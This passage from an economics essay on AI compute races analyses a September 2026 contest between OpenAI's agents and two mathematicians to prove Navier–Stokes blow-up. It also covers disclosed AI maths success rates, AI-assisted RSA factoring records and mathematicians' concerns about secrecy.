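The models of hidden spending don't fit the data-centre race very well. Large technology firms publish their investment every quarter and announce plans for the coming year, so each can see what the others have spent and respond. The race is more like the dollar auction, in which players see each other's bids and keep raising their own. The firms raised their spending plans during 2026, which is consistent with this kind of bidding but could also be a shared response to growing demand.

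Annual investment figures leave out some commitments. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion in future purchases and had another $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations. These commitments total about $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Rivals can see the totals in Alphabet's filings.

Other arrangements are harder to follow. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings when they are finished in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald, who has tracked these accounts for years, couldn't tell whether Meta's 20% would count towards its reported investment. The BIS annual report says that outside companies increasingly build data centres and lease them to technology firms under long contracts with exit clauses. The terms are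 usually poorly disclosed, and borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. A firm that can leave a lease early has committed less than its announcements suggest, and its rivals may not know this.

It is easier to see how much companies spend than what they spend it on. Microsoft invested $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that roughly half went on processors for cloud customers, the company's own products and research, and on replacing old equipment. A rival can't tell from this how much computing power Microsoft is using to train new models. No developer discloses how it divides its spending between individual models and research that will also benefit later ones.

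Outsiders' estimates don't fill this gap reliably. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power used to train Claude models. Rivals may know more than the public, since researchers often move between laboratories, but they could be overestimating it too.

In a lottery contest, the effect of such a mistake depends on who makes it. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million to laboratory A and $50 million to laboratory B. In equilibrium, A spends $22.2 million and B spends $11.1 million. If A wrongly believes that B is spending $20 million, it raises its own spending to $24.7 million. If B wrongly believes that A is spending $40 million, it cuts its spending to $4.7 million. Overestimating a leader's computing power could therefore lead weaker rivals to spend less, while overestimating a follower's would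 lead the leader to spend more.

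## A case from mathematics: the race to solve Navier–Stokes in September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to speed up without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer.

In September 2026, OpenAI, using about 10,000 AI agents, found that a fluid's speed can grow without limit, which mathematicians call a blow-up. The company had started work after hearing a false rumour that someone else had already solved the problem.

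### The sequence of events

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent most of a year on related equations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both they and OpenAI relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that an outside force can make a frictionless fluid blow up, but the force in their proof was too irregular to meet the terms of the prize and still had to be made smooth.

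The table combines dates from Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and programmer Simon Willison's blog post about the announcement, also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
| August 22 | They have a computer-checked proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, with a smooth outside force |
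| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and launches its agents |
| September 5 | The agents prove blow-up for Navier–Stokes, about 88 hours after the launch |
| September 6 | OpenAI has a computer-checked proof and contacts Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results just before midnight |
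| September 8 | OpenAI announces its proof |

OpenAI first set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a few other important problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, proving that a frictionless fluid can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems.

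The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model writes), about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million and everything else $8.5 million. The actual costs could be higher or lower, since the internal model's running costs are not public. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* also reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

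It is much less clear what the other 170 billion tokens produced. The only other result OpenAI named was the one on frictionless fluids, and 100 agents can account for only a small part of the total. In October, OpenAI published advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems, so some of the September work may have contributed to those.

### What each side knew

Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force and had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes itself until it contacted them to propose a joint announcement. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the launch by saying the company had heard about Anthropic's models and was "curious if ours could do it too".

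Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted more time to write up their proofs. After hearing that news of a breakthrough had reached OpenAI, they contacted the company and learned that it had a team working on a related problem. They then published sooner than they had planned.

The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI learned anything beyond the rumour. Buckmaster alleges that the company found out about his method and adopted it, and he has asked whether drafts he entered into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, played a part. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

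According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said the agents solved the Euler problem by a totally different method from the pair's, but the agents' Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar one. The similarity doesn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy was already public.

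If ideas did leak, Buckmaster and Alpöge's work contributed to part of their rival's progress, which economists would call a spillover. Otherwise, the only information that passed between the two sides was one piece of false news.

### How the models apply

The main prize was reputation. The $1 million cash prize can't explain the spending, because OpenAI said it did not intend to claim it, and at public prices the Navier–Stokes tokens alone would have cost more than six times that amount. Willison thinks OpenAI saw an opportunity to demonstrate the power of its latest model. Outsiders don't know what that was worth to the company, so they can't calculate what share of the prize's value it spent.

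The winner also didn't get all the credit. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with their Euler result. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

The rumour had two opposite effects on the incentive to compete, much as a rival's progress does in Choi's model. It suggested that AI could solve the problem, but also that the prize might already be gone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory thinks it has a 10% chance of finding a proof, being first is worth $40 million, and an attempt costs $6 million. It would expect to lose $2 million, so it stays out. Then it hears that a rival has an unpublished proof. It raises its estimate of its own chance to 60%, but expects only half the credit, worth $20 million. It now expects to gain $6 million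 after costs, so it starts work. A false rumour can therefore set off an attempt that a laboratory would otherwise reject.

OpenAI's attempt may have been worth making anyway. The company says it also launched the attempt because its new model was performing far better than earlier ones. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, apparently including Millennium problems. A better model was a good reason to try again, since the earlier attempts may have failed only because the models weren't good enough yet.

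OpenAI also did several things that a planner would do. It tried easier problems before committing most of its agents. It gave separate groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can blow up. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, which made them less likely to all fail for the same reason. Rival companies do not usually share their best ideas with each other, but OpenAI later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on, so the groups did not have to keep rediscovering the same things.

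The two sides duplicated only part of each other's work. Their Euler results differ, and only OpenAI proved the full Navier–Stokes result. The overlap was in making the force smooth, which both sides needed to do, and neither could see that the other was working on it.

### Which parts of the waste can be counted

| Cost | What is known | How much was wasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes | 130 billion tokens, or $6.5 million at public prices | Depends on how soon someone else would have found a proof |
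| OpenAI's work on other problems | 170 billion tokens, or $8.5 million at public prices | Some of it, but the Euler result helped with Navier–Stokes, and other attempts may have helped later |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge's work | Most of a year, cost unknown | Probably a small part, since they proved new results |
| Rushed writing | Buckmaster called one of the pair's papers "AI slop" | The extra work for readers and for whoever rewrites it |
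| Attempts by anyone else who heard the rumour | Nothing | Unknown |

Only the two rows on OpenAI's tokens have a price, and neither price equals the amount wasted. The $8.5 million is an upper limit on what OpenAI could have lost on the other problems, if the public price is about right. OpenAI learned something about its new model even from failed attempts.

The paper was rushed, like the protein structures that Hill and Stein studied. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a checked proof more than two weeks before they published and had meant to use the time to make it readable.

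The proof is valuable, and this partly justifies spending a few million dollars on it, although the value isn't practical, at least for now. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed, so Quanta Magazine sees no immediate practical consequences. The magazine considers the result important because it shows that familiar physical laws have deeply counterintuitive consequences. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he likewise knows of no direct applications for the results OpenAI published in October, but has no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas.

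But whether the money was well spent depends on what would have happened without it. If someone else would have proved the theorem later, OpenAI's money bought only an earlier date. At an interest rate of 5%, having a proof six months sooner is worth about 2.4% of its value, so spending $6.5 million would make sense only if the proof was worth at least $270 million to society. If the proof would otherwise have come ten years later, it would need to be worth only $17 million.

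A short wait seems more likely. Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close to a related result, and AI models were improving from month to month. A later model might also have found the proof for less money. It is quite possible that the proof was worth far more than it cost and that society would still have lost little by waiting.

### Estimating feasibility from success rates

A laboratory considering such a race can estimate its chances from how often AI has solved similar problems. The largest sample comes from October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model solved or advanced about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully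 solved and another 27% solved in special cases. By OpenAI's assessment, then, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

Failed attempts also raise the cost of each result. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each problem solved or advanced cost about 11 times that, or between $1,100 and $11,000.

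Many announcements leave out failed attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026), writing on August 1, took this to be the cost per problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If so, at $2,000 per problem, the ten solutions would have cost about $1 million, or about $100,000 each.

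The table compares success rates. The figure for FrontierMath, a collection of open problems kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, comes from the newsletter Understanding AI, as does the guess that OpenAI's rate in August was at most 1% to 5%. First Proof was a test on ten lemmas, or intermediate results, whose authors had proved them but not published the proofs. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports the outcome.

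| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Proof, OpenAI's entry | 10 | 5 apparently correct | 50% |
| FrontierMath open problems | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 500, by rumour | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 solved or advanced | 9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions only | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |

The difference between 2% and 9% can determine whether a laboratory should try. If an attempt costs $2,000 and a solution is worth $50,000, the laboratory breaks even at a success rate of 4%. If it knew only that OpenAI had solved ten problems, it couldn't tell whether the success rate was above or below 4%.

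Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that "we know nothing about the failure rate" behind the October results. This was too strong, since OpenAI gave the number of problems it had tried. Marcus had a stronger case about the procedure, because OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a failure came from a hard problem or a poor attempt.

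The choice of problems also matters. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, five times the rate in October. One way to prevent companies from choosing flattering lists is to use lists that mathematicians drew up in advance, such as the Millennium problems or Ben Green's 100 open problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests counting how quickly such problems are solved, but calls this a crude measure. This measure shows how fast the field is moving, but not how many attempts failed.

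Even an honestly reported rate applies only to attempts of a similar size. The Navier–Stokes effort used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result. An effort with 10,000 agents might solve a problem that three hours of work had not.

The rates also go out of date quickly. The October results included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, itself a major advance, and the full solution followed within seven weeks, in November. A laboratory that had taken the partial result as the limit of what AI could do would have been wrong.

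### A race with less doubt about feasibility

Two factoring records, also set in September 2026, offer a contrast. An RSA challenge number is the product of two large primes, and factoring one shows what size of encryption key an attacker could break. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19. Both used AI agents to adapt existing software to graphics chips, then ran it on idle machines.

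Everyone knew that the factors existed and that established methods would find them with enough computing power. The main doubts were about cost and who would finish first. Adding computing power reliably brings such a result closer, whereas adding 10,000 agents to the work on Navier–Stokes would have achieved nothing if the proof had been beyond their abilities.

Little of the spending on the two records was duplicated, because the factors of one number don't help with another. Using idle machines also kept the cost to society low. But if two teams had secretly worked on the same number, the slower team's computation would have been almost entirely wasted, since it would have produced the same two primes.

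### Secrecy and the supply of open problems

The Navier–Stokes race may do the most harm to people who took no part in it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on September 11, contains a declaration signed by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories argue that solving famous problems is only a means to understanding, and that AI companies' push to solve them as a benchmark harms the field. Companies often rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time to explain new ideas or credit earlier work. Mathematicians also use open problems to train students, and fear that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground".

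In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao also warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions if a mere rumour can trigger a huge AI effort. He describes good open problems as a non-renewable resource that people are now mining. That makes them a commons, like the undiscovered products in Luttmer's model.

The race shows how much such secrecy could slow research. Both sides relied on a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made public before they could complete it. If the two had kept it to themselves until they had a full proof, neither side could have built on it, and the proof might have come much later. They shared it, and others finished the work. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves", Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine. The firms Akcigit and Liu describe hide dead ends, which leads rivals to waste money. Hiding promising ideas could be worse, because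 nobody else could build on them.

The evidence that this is happening is limited. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept their work private before the race began, as mathematicians often do with unfinished proofs. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa also received much credit, so mathematicians still have a reason to publish early. Tao warned about incentives, and it will take time to see how mathematicians respond to them.

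In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) argues that mathematicians should be celebrating. He points out that they themselves offered $1 million for a solution, without excluding computers, when they could have paid people to work on the problem instead. If the search itself had benefits, he argues, most of them should have appeared during the many decades people had already spent on it. He adds that nobody lamented the loss of a goal when Grigori Perelman solved another Millennium problem alone in 2002, and that students can still attempt a problem someone else has solved.

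Gans is right that a prize for an answer encourages people to find the answer by whatever means they have. His claim about the search is less convincing, because the search was still producing benefits. Martínez-Zoroa introduced the decisive techniques in his 2021 dissertation and was still developing them with Córdoba. The point about students doesn't address Tao's worry either, which is about ideas for problems that nobody has yet solved.

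An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped assemble asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, according to TechSpot. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publishing but continued testing, which it said was important for developing its tools. Such a request is in effect a spending cap that nobody enforces, so even a company that agreed with it might keep testing for fear that a rival would.

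### What one case can't establish

The public knows about this race because it ended in a proof and a dispute. If the agents had failed, OpenAI might well have said nothing, and outsiders would have had no reason to ask what the attempt cost. Races that produce only losses are likely to go unrecorded, so nobody can estimate average waste from the successful ones.

Success also doesn't show that entering was a good decision. An attempt with a 10% chance of success will sometimes succeed even when it isn't worth its cost. To judge OpenAI's decision, one would need to know what chance of success it expected on September 1 and how much it was prepared to spend before giving up.

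The case also cannot show how much the rumour mattered. It reached OpenAI four days after the company had started training a much better model, and either the rumour or the model could have been enough to start the work. Separating their effects would require comparing OpenAI with a laboratory that had an equally good model but heard no rumour, or one that heard the rumour but had only an older model. Other laboratories may have heard the rumour and spent money on the same problem without success, but none has announced such an attempt.
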